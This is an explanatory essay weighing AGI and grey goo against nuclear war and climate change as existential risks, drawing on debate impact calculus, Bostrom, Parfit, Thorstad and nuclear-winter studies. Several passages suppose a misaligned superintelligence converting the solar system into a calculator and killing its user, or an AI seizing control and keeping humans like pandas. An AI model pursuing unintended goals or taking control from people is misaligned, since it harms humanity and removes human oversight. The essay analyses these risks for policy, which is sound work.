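# Do artificial general intelligence and grey goo outweigh nuclear war and climate change? The existential-risk argument for policy priorities

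## The argument and the terms it uses

Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Some researchers who study them have argued that governments should worry less about nuclear war and climate change, which would probably leave survivors, and more about future technologies that could kill everyone. Their main examples are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and self-replicating nanotechnology. American school and college debaters argue about the same comparison. Their terms for weighing disasters are a useful place to start because they give separate names to the considerations the researchers' argument depends on.

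### How debaters compare harms

In policy debate, the affirmative team proposes a plan and argues that it would prevent some harm. The negative team argues that the plan would cause a different harm. If the judge believes both teams, the decision depends on which harm matters more. Debaters call the harms "impacts" and the weighing "impact calculus". The National Speech & Debate Association's teaching guide *Lesson 10* describes impact calculus as arguably the most important skill for winning rounds.

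A companion lesson plan, the National Speech & Debate Association's *Impact Calculus*, gives three main criteria. Magnitude is the size of the harm, including who suffers it and whether everyone dies. Probability is how likely the harm is, and timeframe is how soon it would come. In the lesson's example, the affirmative team wants to prevent an economic collapse that could lead to a third world war, and the negative team replies that the plan could start a war with China. Each team then claims that the harm it warns of "outweighs" the other because it is larger, more likely or sooner.

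These criteria can conflict, so a judge needs a rule for trading them off. CEDA's *Impacts*, a guide for college debaters, gives the example of a plan with a one per cent chance of averting an act of nuclear terrorism that would certainly end in extinction. The plan is also certain to spread nuclear weapons to more countries, and that spread carries a one per cent chance of extinction. A judge who puts magnitude first votes for the plan, one who puts probability first votes against it, and one who multiplies probability by magnitude has a tie, since each team has shown a one per cent chance of extinction. The argument about AGI and nanotechnology usually relies on this multiplication.

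On timeframe, CEDA compares nuclear terrorism expected soon with climate damage expected in 2100. The guide favours acting on the nearer danger because people have decades to find another remedy for the later one.

Debaters use several further comparisons:

- **Reversibility.** A government can restore civil liberties that it suspended in a crisis, but nobody can restore the dead.
- **Inclusion.** A global war would include a war over Taiwan, so a team that proves the global war has already counted the regional one.
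- **Root cause.** If war causes genocide, preventing war prevents some genocide too.

A related argument is that one harm "turns the case", meaning it makes the other side's harm worse. The National Speech & Debate Association gives the example of an economic decline that pushes countries towards cheaper, dirtier fuel and so speeds up global warming.

Grey goo is the runaway spread of self-replicating machines. A stock illustration of the probability criterion compares it with economic collapse and concludes that the collapse outweighs because it is more realistic. Many students will have met grey goo only as the less likely harm in this comparison. The advice that goes with the example is to ask for historical evidence, beyond theory, before treating a harm as probable. That test rules out grey goo, but it also rules out human extinction from any cause, since it has never happened, and in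 1944 it would have ruled out nuclear war. A judge who multiplies probability by magnitude cannot dismiss a harm just because it is less probable, since a small chance of a vast loss may still outweigh a good chance of a moderate one.

In practice, though, debaters have attached extinction to nearly everything. CEDA describes a kind of arms race in which teams noticed that they could win on magnitude alone by claiming extinction, the largest possible magnitude, and the easiest defence for their opponents was to claim it too. Teams came to argue extinction scenarios for climate change, disease, a strike on Iran and the collapse of the Mexican state, while harms short of extinction got less discussion than they deserved. Because the format rewards such claims, debaters' routine arguments that something "causes extinction" are very weak evidence that it would.

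### Existential risk, AGI and grey goo

The researchers take their definition of existential risk from *Existential Risks* (2002), an article by the Oxford philosopher Bostrom. He sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would be harmed). An "endurable" risk is one that its victims can recover from or learn to live with, while a "terminal" risk kills or irreversibly cripples them.

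| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

He adds probability to the grid as a third dimension. An existential risk, in the bottom right-hand corner, is one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

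Under this definition, whether a disaster is existential depends on whether humanity could recover, not on how many people die. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, moderate global warming and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from each, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. A disaster with millions of survivors would count as existential if they never rebuilt, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and oil. He calls that kind of outcome a "crunch" and a sudden extinction a "bang".

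"Risk" here is also relative to what people know. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but they were not sure of that at the time, so Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk. By this standard, a danger gets onto the list easily. A policymaker can infer from its inclusion that someone could not rule it out, but very little about how likely it is.

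AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The main worry about both is misalignment, the pursuit of goals that the system's makers and users did not intend. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is relevant to AGI only if AGI would lead to superintelligence or could do comparable damage without it.

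Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery that would build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. Its central device, the assembler, would use a design, feedstock chemicals and energy to produce a large range of structures. A replicator is a machine that makes copies of itself from the materials around it. Grey goo is the scenario in which replicators, whatever their colour or texture, accidentally escape control and copy themselves until they have consumed the biosphere. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, prefer the term "global ecophagy", the conversion of the world's living matter into more machines.

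Releasing replicators as a weapon is a separate case from releasing them by accident, even if the machines are identical. Bostrom lists the two separately and considers the accident the smaller concern, but he warns that an arms race could blur the line between them, much as missiles on hair-trigger alert create a risk of accidental nuclear war.

### Who has made the comparison

The idea that extinction outranks every other harm predates its use in arguments about AI and nanotechnology. Jonathan Schell applied it to nuclear weapons in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), at the height of the American argument over a nuclear freeze. Cheshier, a university debate director, sets out Schell's reasoning in *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?*, a column for debaters. Because a full-scale nuclear war might destroy every future generation along with the present one, Schell considered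 the stake infinite. He reasoned that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people should treat the possibility of extinction as they would its certainty.

Debaters had by then been reading Schell aloud for almost twenty years, usually to show that the risk of nuclear war outweighs individual rights. Cheshier thought they overused him. Taken literally, the claim that extinction is an infinite loss makes a one per cent chance of nuclear war as bad as a 99 per cent chance, which doesn't help anyone choose between the two. Schell also denied that preventing extinction would justify every possible action. The later writers, in effect, kept Schell's view of extinction but doubted that nuclear war was its most likely cause.

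The grey goo scenario comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book introduced the term "nanotechnology" for machines that would make atomically precise products, an idea Drexler took from the physicist Richard Feynman. He warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In the passage that later authors quote, he compares them to viruses and fruit flies, which people already have trouble controlling.

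Drexler later stopped seeing accidental grey goo as a serious worry. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, presented the paper as a scientific answer to an "overactive fear of grey goo" in its press release *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he still thought advanced nanotechnologies raised serious concerns.

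*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* by the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the direct comparison with older weapons to a wide public. Joy compared the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could use them. Their products could also copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". According to The Register's summary (2000), Joy believed these technologies posed greater dangers than the last century's weapons of mass destruction.

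That is a somewhat different argument from the one about survivors. Joy feared extinction, but much of his case concerns how many people could start a disaster, which affects its probability. He also relied on forecasts. He thought computing power might allow an intelligent robot by 2030 and that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work at all, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, although an assembler requires much more than a molecular circuit.

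Two years later, Bostrom called nuclear Armageddon and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the twenty-first century. He still listed all-out nuclear war and runaway global warming as possible causes of human extinction, and he tentatively ranked nuclear war above badly programmed superintelligence. He argued that nobody could be sure humanity would survive such a war, that its effects on climate were poorly understood, and that survivors living in stone-age conditions might die out later. He did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk.

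Reason's *The End of Humanity* reports on a conference on global catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute held at Oxford in 2008. The magazine's science correspondent wrote that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither was an existential risk, by which he meant a risk of human extinction. One of them, Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, still estimated that a full nuclear exchange would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. The correspondent then wrote that self-improving AI and nanotechnology would be existential risks.

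The report supports his claim about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the conference that an unfriendly superintelligence would kill everyone, that there would be nowhere to hide from it, and that people would have one chance to get the design right. According to Reason, the nanotechnology speakers, Phoenix (Drexler's co-author four years earlier) and his colleague Michael Treder, talked about desktop factories that could make weapons of any sort, strong incentives to strike first, mass unemployment, and a possible world dictatorship in which "we could all be enslaved". Permanent enslavement might well be existential in Bostrom's wider sense, but it is not extinction, and the report does not mention grey goo. The conference therefore lends some support to the claim that experts ranked AI above nuclear war, but hardly any to the same claim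 about grey goo.

### The six premises

None of these authors lays the argument out step by step. A version strong enough to support the conclusion about policy needs six premises:

1. Human extinction is far worse than a global catastrophe that leaves survivors.
2. Nuclear war and climate change would very probably leave survivors, who would recover.
3. AGI and replicators could leave no survivors.
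4. The probability of their doing so is high enough to matter.
5. Decision-makers should rank risks by multiplying probability by magnitude.
6. Policy should follow that ranking.

Premise 1 is a claim about value that takes the debaters' criteria of magnitude and reversibility to their limit. Premise 2 makes two factual claims, that humanity would survive and that it would recover. Both must hold, because a war whose survivors never rebuilt would also be an existential catastrophe. The words "very probably" allow for a chance that nuclear war would cause extinction. However small that chance is, the rule in premise 5 multiplies it by the same enormous loss that it applies to AGI, so nuclear war stays in the comparison as a possible cause of extinction as well as of hundreds of millions of deaths.

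The argument has no separate premise about timeframe, but timeframe matters to premise 4, because a probability means little without a stated period, and to premise 6, because a distant danger may leave time for a later generation to deal with it.

Someone could reach similar priorities without the multiplication. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. This is close to the view of the judge who puts magnitude first, because a war that killed a billion people would count as okay if the rest could recover. He describes the rule as only a prima facie suggestion, since there are moral aims besides preventing existential disaster. He also says that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if human action can make it much more or less probable. That is a reason to doubt premise 6 as it stands,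 since a government may be able to do little about the largest risk on a list.

Premises 3 and 4 name particular technologies and must hold for each one separately. Someone can consistently accept the argument for AGI, because they think it might well be built this century and might escape control, and reject it for grey goo, because they think accidental grey goo is physically far-fetched or easy for engineers to avoid. The debaters' stock example has the same limit. Showing that grey goo is less likely than an economic collapse does not change the probability of an AI catastrophe, and it does not settle the case of replicators deliberately built as weapons.

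## Magnitude: why extinction is said to be worse than a catastrophe with survivors

The first premise, that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, owes most to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to disagree, because the first war would kill billions and the second would kill only one per cent more of the world's people.

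Parfit's reason was what the survivors and their descendants could still do. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old, so if the surviving one per cent rebuilt it, nearly all of human history would still lie ahead. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, disputes the priorities some of Parfit's followers draw from this, but he sets out the losses from extinction fairly. Unthinkably many people would never live. Projects generations had worked on would stay unfinished, every nation, culture and family would end, and there would be no more art, science, music or philosophy.

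Only the first of these losses grows in proportion to the number of people who would otherwise have lived. The end of music would be terrible, but it is hard to believe that it would be a million times worse if the audience would have been a million times larger. Claims that extinction is millions or billions of times worse than other disasters therefore depend on counting the lives that would never be lived. They also assume that the survivors of those other disasters would recover, which the next section examines. If the one per cent never rebuilt, the first war would be nearly as bad as the second.

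### The size of the future

Bostrom put numbers on Parfit's comparison in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which begins with the loss from delaying space settlement. Until people settle other star systems, the energy from those stars supports no one, and a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness should regret the lives it could have supported. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, because a settled region could last for billions of years, and losing all of it would be far worse than reaching it late. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later authors typically use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, including through extinction, rather than the loss from delay.

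His "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) reaches a similar conclusion even if humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people live here at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. Reducing the chance of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom called these assumptions conservative, since they leave out space settlement and digital minds.

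The calculation is a single multiplication, so the answer depends heavily on the number of people assumed. The table below keeps Bostrom's reduction in risk and changes only that number. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) collects the population figures in every row but the first from other writers.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by a one-in-100-million cut in extinction risk |
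|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8 billion | 80 |
| Future births if fertility stays low | 20–30 billion | 200–300 |
| Ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 1 million |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| A settled Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ |

The last three rows are based on how many people a place could support if humanity filled or nearly filled it. Demographers' projections, which are based on how many children people are likely to have, give much smaller populations. The second row comes from a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At that rate, each generation is smaller than the last, and births eventually dwindle away. Thorstad reports that raising the figure to 1.8 still gives only about thirty billion future people. Groups with large families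 could in principle reverse the decline, though birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too.

Trusting any projection of fertility over many centuries would be rash, and so would assuming that the population will hold steady at a billion for a billion years. Anyone who says that extinction is millions of times worse than the death of half of humanity is relying on one of the lower rows, and should say which.

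### If only people alive now count

Some philosophers use only the first row because they hold a person-affecting view, on which one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, people who never exist lose nothing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss, and adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself.

If only harm to actual people counts, extinction is twice as bad as a disaster that kills half of humanity, because it kills eight billion people instead of four billion. This also reverses Parfit's ranking. Going from peace to a war that kills 99% of people adds 7.92 billion deaths, while going from that war to one that kills everyone adds 80 million, so the first difference is 99 times larger. The ratio may be higher still, because survivors of the first war would suffer terribly and their suffering counts too.

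If extinction is only twice as bad as losing half of humanity, a one per cent chance of extinction counts the same as a two per cent chance of losing half. AGI or grey goo could then no longer outrank nuclear war on magnitude alone, and most of the argument would have to be about probabilities. Eight billion deaths would still be the worst thing that had ever happened, and wanting to prevent them doesn't require a theory about unborn people.

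Parfit also raised the best-known objection to person-affecting views, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up resources and leaves people poorer in two hundred years. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living then would not have existed under a thriftier policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet most people think the government did something wrong. Defenders of person-affecting views also have to explain an asymmetry. Nearly everyone thinks that the misery of a child certain to live in agony is a reason not to create it, so they need to say why the happiness of a happy child is not a reason to create it.

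Defenders of person-affecting views have replies to both points. Counting all possible people equally also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Philosophers haven't settled this dispute. An intermediate position gives weight to unfinished projects and lost cultures but none to unlived lives as such. On that view, extinction would be more than twice as bad as losing half of humanity, though nobody has a good way of saying how much more.

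Thorstad points out that this kind of neutrality about creating people can withstand even astronomical numbers, unlike many other objections. It gives future lives zero weight. If each future life counted for a thousandth of a present one, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would still be worth ten trillion present lives. The value also remains enormous for someone who is 99 per cent confident that future lives don't count, if she multiplies it by her remaining one per cent of doubt. Whether such a small doubt should decide so much depends on whether we should multiply value by probability in this way, a question that comes up again under premise 5.

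### Discounting and continuing risk

Discounting can make a huge future count for much less, because it gives a life less weight the further in the future it is. At a rate of one per cent a year, a life a century from now has about 37 per cent of the weight of a life today, and a life a thousand years from now has about one part in 21,000. The weights of all future years add up to only 100 times the weight of this year, so a billion-year future counts for no more than a century would without discounting.

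Economists have good reasons to discount future money. People will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them, and a pound invested today will grow. Neither reason implies that suffering will be less bad in the year 3000. Discounting welfare at one per cent a year would justify causing twenty thousand deaths a thousand years from now to prevent one similar death today, which is hard to defend morally. A better reason to give distant lives less weight is that humanity may die out before they begin.

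Thorstad builds his argument on that possibility. The model in *High risk, low reward*, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. Nothing has value after extinction. Humanity enjoys the first century's value with probability 1 − *r*, the second's with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, which gives an expected value of

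*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth 999 centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a century, but only four if it is 20 per cent. Thorstad chose 20 per cent because researchers who worry about extinction have given similar figures for the present century.

The formula changes Parfit's comparison even for someone who counts all future people equally. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, if humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries' worth of life in total, including this one. Extinction would eliminate all five, while a war that killed 99 per cent of people, followed by full recovery after a hundred years, would eliminate about one, so extinction would be about five times as bad. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be about a thousand times as bad. In this model, the people most alarmed about continuing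 risk should therefore see the smallest gap between extinction and a catastrophe with survivors.

The same formula gives the value of prevention. Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*. The two *r*s cancel, so the policy is worth *f* × *v* whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or two per cent. Removing it entirely is worth one century, which is a great deal but is the most that reducing this century's risk can be worth. A policy that removed only one trillionth of the risk might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

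Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. With an extinction risk of one per cent a century, the expected number of future lives falls to about 100 billion, and at 20 per cent to four billion, about half of today's population. Bostrom's "one-millionth of one percentage point", or one in 100 million, is also less modest than it sounds. To have even that chance of lasting the full billion years, humanity would need to bring its risk below about two in a million per century and keep it there.

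Assuming that later centuries will be better or more populous strengthens the case for reducing existential risk less than one might expect. *High risk, low reward* considers a future in which each century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If the risk is 0.02 per cent, the same relative cut is worth about five million times that value. Fast growth therefore makes the cut enormously valuable only if one thinks the risk is already low. Without growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value if the starting risk is 20 per cent.

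### The time of perils

Someone who thinks the danger is high today can still argue that the future is vast if they expect the danger to pass soon. The "time of perils" hypothesis, which writers usually trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, but that a civilisation that learns to control those means will be safe afterwards. The next table gives Thorstad's results for a ten per cent relative cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20 per cent a century until the perils end. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

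| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of peril has to be short, and the period after it has to be very safe. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces that chance every day for a year. Both can expect a long life if they survive. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving Saturday. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever she does on the first day, so she might do better to enjoy it.

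Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to reduce the risk this far. Thorstad finds this thin on detail, and he uses the example of a united world to show how little one kind of wisdom might achieve. China and India each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people. If either joined a united world, its government would have at most seven times as many people to protect, which might make it care seven times as much about extinction. The hypothesis requires a drop in risk that is orders of magnitude larger.

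Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argues that as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, a society that allocates its resources well enough can drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but has doubts about its application. In the model, consumption causes the danger, whereas people who expect a catastrophe mostly blame new technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. And governments may not allocate resources well, because each country would rather let others pay for protection that benefits everyone.

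Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. This may be the most important route to safety. If that is right, AGI has two roles in the argument, unlike accidental grey goo. It is the danger that premise 3 names, and it may also be the reason to expect the very long future that makes extinction so bad.

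A further reply doesn't require belief in the time of perils. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that, after this century, risk falls for good to one in a million per century, and a 99 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. Surviving the century is then worth about 10,000 centuries of human life, almost all of which comes from the unlikely case. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against people who are confident that high risk will continue. For someone who is unsure, it doesn't show that the expected future is small, but it does show that the size of that future depends on a possibility for which there is little evidence.

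### Permanent losses short of extinction

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, whose work Thorstad draws on, raise a different objection. They are willing to count future people fully, but they doubt whether a population that has lost many of its members would grow back to the size it would otherwise have reached.

In one of their examples, a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of the world's capital (factories, machines and other productive wealth). Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before and earns the same wage, so in standard economic models of fertility, each has the same number of children. The population then stays at half the size it would otherwise have been. The war prevents half as many future lives as extinction would, so extinction is twice as bad. Counting only people alive now gives the same factor, even though this calculation gives every future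 person full weight. If the reasoning held for Parfit's 99 per cent war, extinction would be about one per cent worse than that war.

Whether survivors make up the lost population depends on what determines fertility. If land and food limit the population, as Malthus thought, survivors have more to eat and raise larger families, which produces the recovery that Parfit's argument needs. If family size depends on custom, the gap remains. If a disaster spares the capital and the shortage of workers pushes up wages, parents give up more income when they spend time on children, and the gap may even widen. Malthus's account fits the last two centuries badly, because birth rates have fallen while incomes have risen.

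These models are probably unreliable over a million years, though, because they describe people in a functioning modern economy. The survivors of a 99 per cent loss might have little contraception and no pensions, and people in those conditions have usually had large families. A population also needs only a brief period of high fertility in all that time to return to whatever its environment can support. Still, the work does show that recovery in numbers is an assumption that needs defending. It isn't obviously safe for a moderate catastrophe, such as the loss of a third of humanity in an otherwise intact world.

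### Whether the future would be good

The argument so far assumes that survival is worth having. Bostrom acknowledged that his definition of a sudden extinction disaster assumes that "it is not worse to be alive". If Schopenhauer was right that non-existence is better, extinction would not be a disaster. Few people agree with Schopenhauer, but premise 1 can fail even if he was wrong. It is true only if the future is good on average, with each possible future weighted by its probability, and a small chance of an outcome such as a permanent and cruel tyranny could lower that average considerably. A larger future increases the harm of such an outcome as much as it increases the value of good ones.

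The usual answer is that people try to improve their lives and rarely seek misery for its own sake, so a surviving humanity would have time to correct its mistakes. This is a fair reason for hope about most futures, but a much weaker one in the case of a tyranny that nobody could remove, or of animals and digital minds whose suffering might matter little to those in charge.

The quality of the future also matters for maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb about maximising the chance of an okay outcome. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, doubt that futures divide this way. In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a one per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would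 make civilisation more authoritarian and permanently reduce its value by five per cent. The expected value is 99 per cent of what a free and safe future would be worth without the government, and 95 per cent with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because the less free future counts as okay.

Bostrom's defence is that good enough civilisations might all approach the best possible course over time, so the five per cent would not be lost permanently. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator could find out what is morally best and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. They still consider existential risk important, but they expect that AGI could make some arrangements of power and values effectively permanent, and they think improving those arrangements may do as much good as preventing extinction.

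AGI is harder to place on a scale of magnitude than grey goo. An AI system that took control and kept humanity alive, as people keep giant pandas, would count as an existential catastrophe even though it left survivors. But Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. If AI systems replaced humanity and lived worthwhile lives, much of the value of the future might remain even though every human was dead. Grey goo would leave no people and no successors, provided that the replicators could consume the biosphere.

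## Nuclear war and climate change: could they end humanity?

Premise 2 is that nuclear war and climate change would very probably leave survivors, who would recover. The explosions alone wouldn't come close to killing everyone. If 4,400 weapons, each six or seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, went off over cities in seven countries, they would directly kill about 360 million people, roughly five per cent of humanity. The fires are the serious reason to doubt that humanity would survive, because enough smoke in the upper atmosphere could ruin harvests worldwide for years.

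### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear explosion starts fires with its flash of heat, which can ignite materials kilometres away, and with its blast, which puts out some flames but leaves smouldering rubble. If a city has enough densely packed fuel and the wind is light, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a fast-rising column of hot air that pulls in more air from every side and carries soot upward. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But in the stratosphere, above the weather, sunlight heats the soot and the air around it, which lifts the soot higher still. It can stay there for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight.

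The scientists who worked this out in the early 1980s called the result "nuclear winter". *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that research later that decade moderated the most extreme forecasts of freezing but supported the general conclusion. Interest in the subject faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when a group around Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon of the University of Colorado began to study smaller wars with newer climate models.

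In 2022 Robock, Toon and their colleagues estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They used a climate model to find how six amounts of soot, from five to 150 million tonnes, would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They fed those changes into a model of maize, rice, wheat and soybean crops, and the changes at sea into a model of fisheries. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year, and that people would eat half of the food crops that normally go to livestock. The team then calculated how many people each country could keep alive at the end of the second year if it gave them 1,911 kilocalories a day and gave everybody else nothing.

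| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
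| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also a target. The researchers used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion and did not subtract the direct deaths from it, so the last two columns overlap.

In the smallest war, the world's crops would provide seven per cent fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger fall than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they would provide about 90 per cent fewer in the third and fourth years. Farmland would be up to 14.8 °C colder and would lose more than two-thirds of its sunlight. For comparison, the planet as a whole was about 5 °C colder than now at the depth of the last ice age.

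Some of the assumptions make the famine worse than it need be. If countries shared food equally, households wasted none, and people ate all the crops now fed to animals, everyone could eat enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot. In the largest war, equal sharing would give each person about 650 kilocalories a day. A body at rest needs more than 1,100, so people could survive only if others got less.

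The calculation also leaves out how farmers and governments might adapt. Farmers could switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and factories might make food from seaweed, wood or natural gas, though probably not quickly enough to help much in the second year. But it also omits shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and ultraviolet damage to crops, which would make food scarcer. The figure of more than five billion deaths is therefore a reasonable estimate if that much soot reaches the stratosphere and people adapt very little, but it doesn't show that a war would put that much soot there.

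### The dispute over soot

The main challenge comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modelled the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Robock and Toon's group had assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, whereas the Los Alamos team simulated the fireball, the spreading fire and the rising smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather could remove it. The cooling was much smaller than in the earlier work, lasted no more than five years and mostly affected the far north. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

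When the Los Alamos team started their climate model with five million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, they got results similar to those of Robock and Toon's group, so the two groups agree fairly well about what that soot would do. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two groups and explains that they disagree about how much soot the fires would make and what kind of fire would follow.

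Robock and his colleagues made four objections. They thought that Reisner's team had put too little fuel in the city, made the wind too strong, left out the heat that rising air gains as water vapour condenses into cloud, and stopped the simulation too soon. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers answered that:

- they had run the model again with a range of fuel loads
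- their wind of 2.4 metres per second was light enough for a firestorm
- the heat from condensation did need more research
- most of the soot that could rise high would do so early on.

They also conceded that their original fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the concrete centres of Indian and Pakistani cities.

In one of the original simulations, about six per cent of the soot had reached the stratosphere within 40 minutes. In the new runs, with far more fuel, the fires made nearly 24 million tonnes of soot, and again about six per cent, or 1.5 million tonnes, got that high. On these figures, adding fuel increases the amount of soot but not the share that reaches the stratosphere.

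Researchers at another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, used a different method in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model and put the resulting soot into a climate model. According to a comment in *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the Livermore team did not say how likely firestorms were, but thought that any that formed might well carry soot high into the atmosphere. If that is right, the main question is whether modern cities would burn in firestorms at all.

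There is very little direct evidence on this. Hiroshima, a largely wooden city, had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not have one on the same scale. Both sides point to forest fires. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it higher, which supports one step in Robock and Toon's account. But those fires put at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount for the smallest war in the table, and forests burn differently from blocks of flats.

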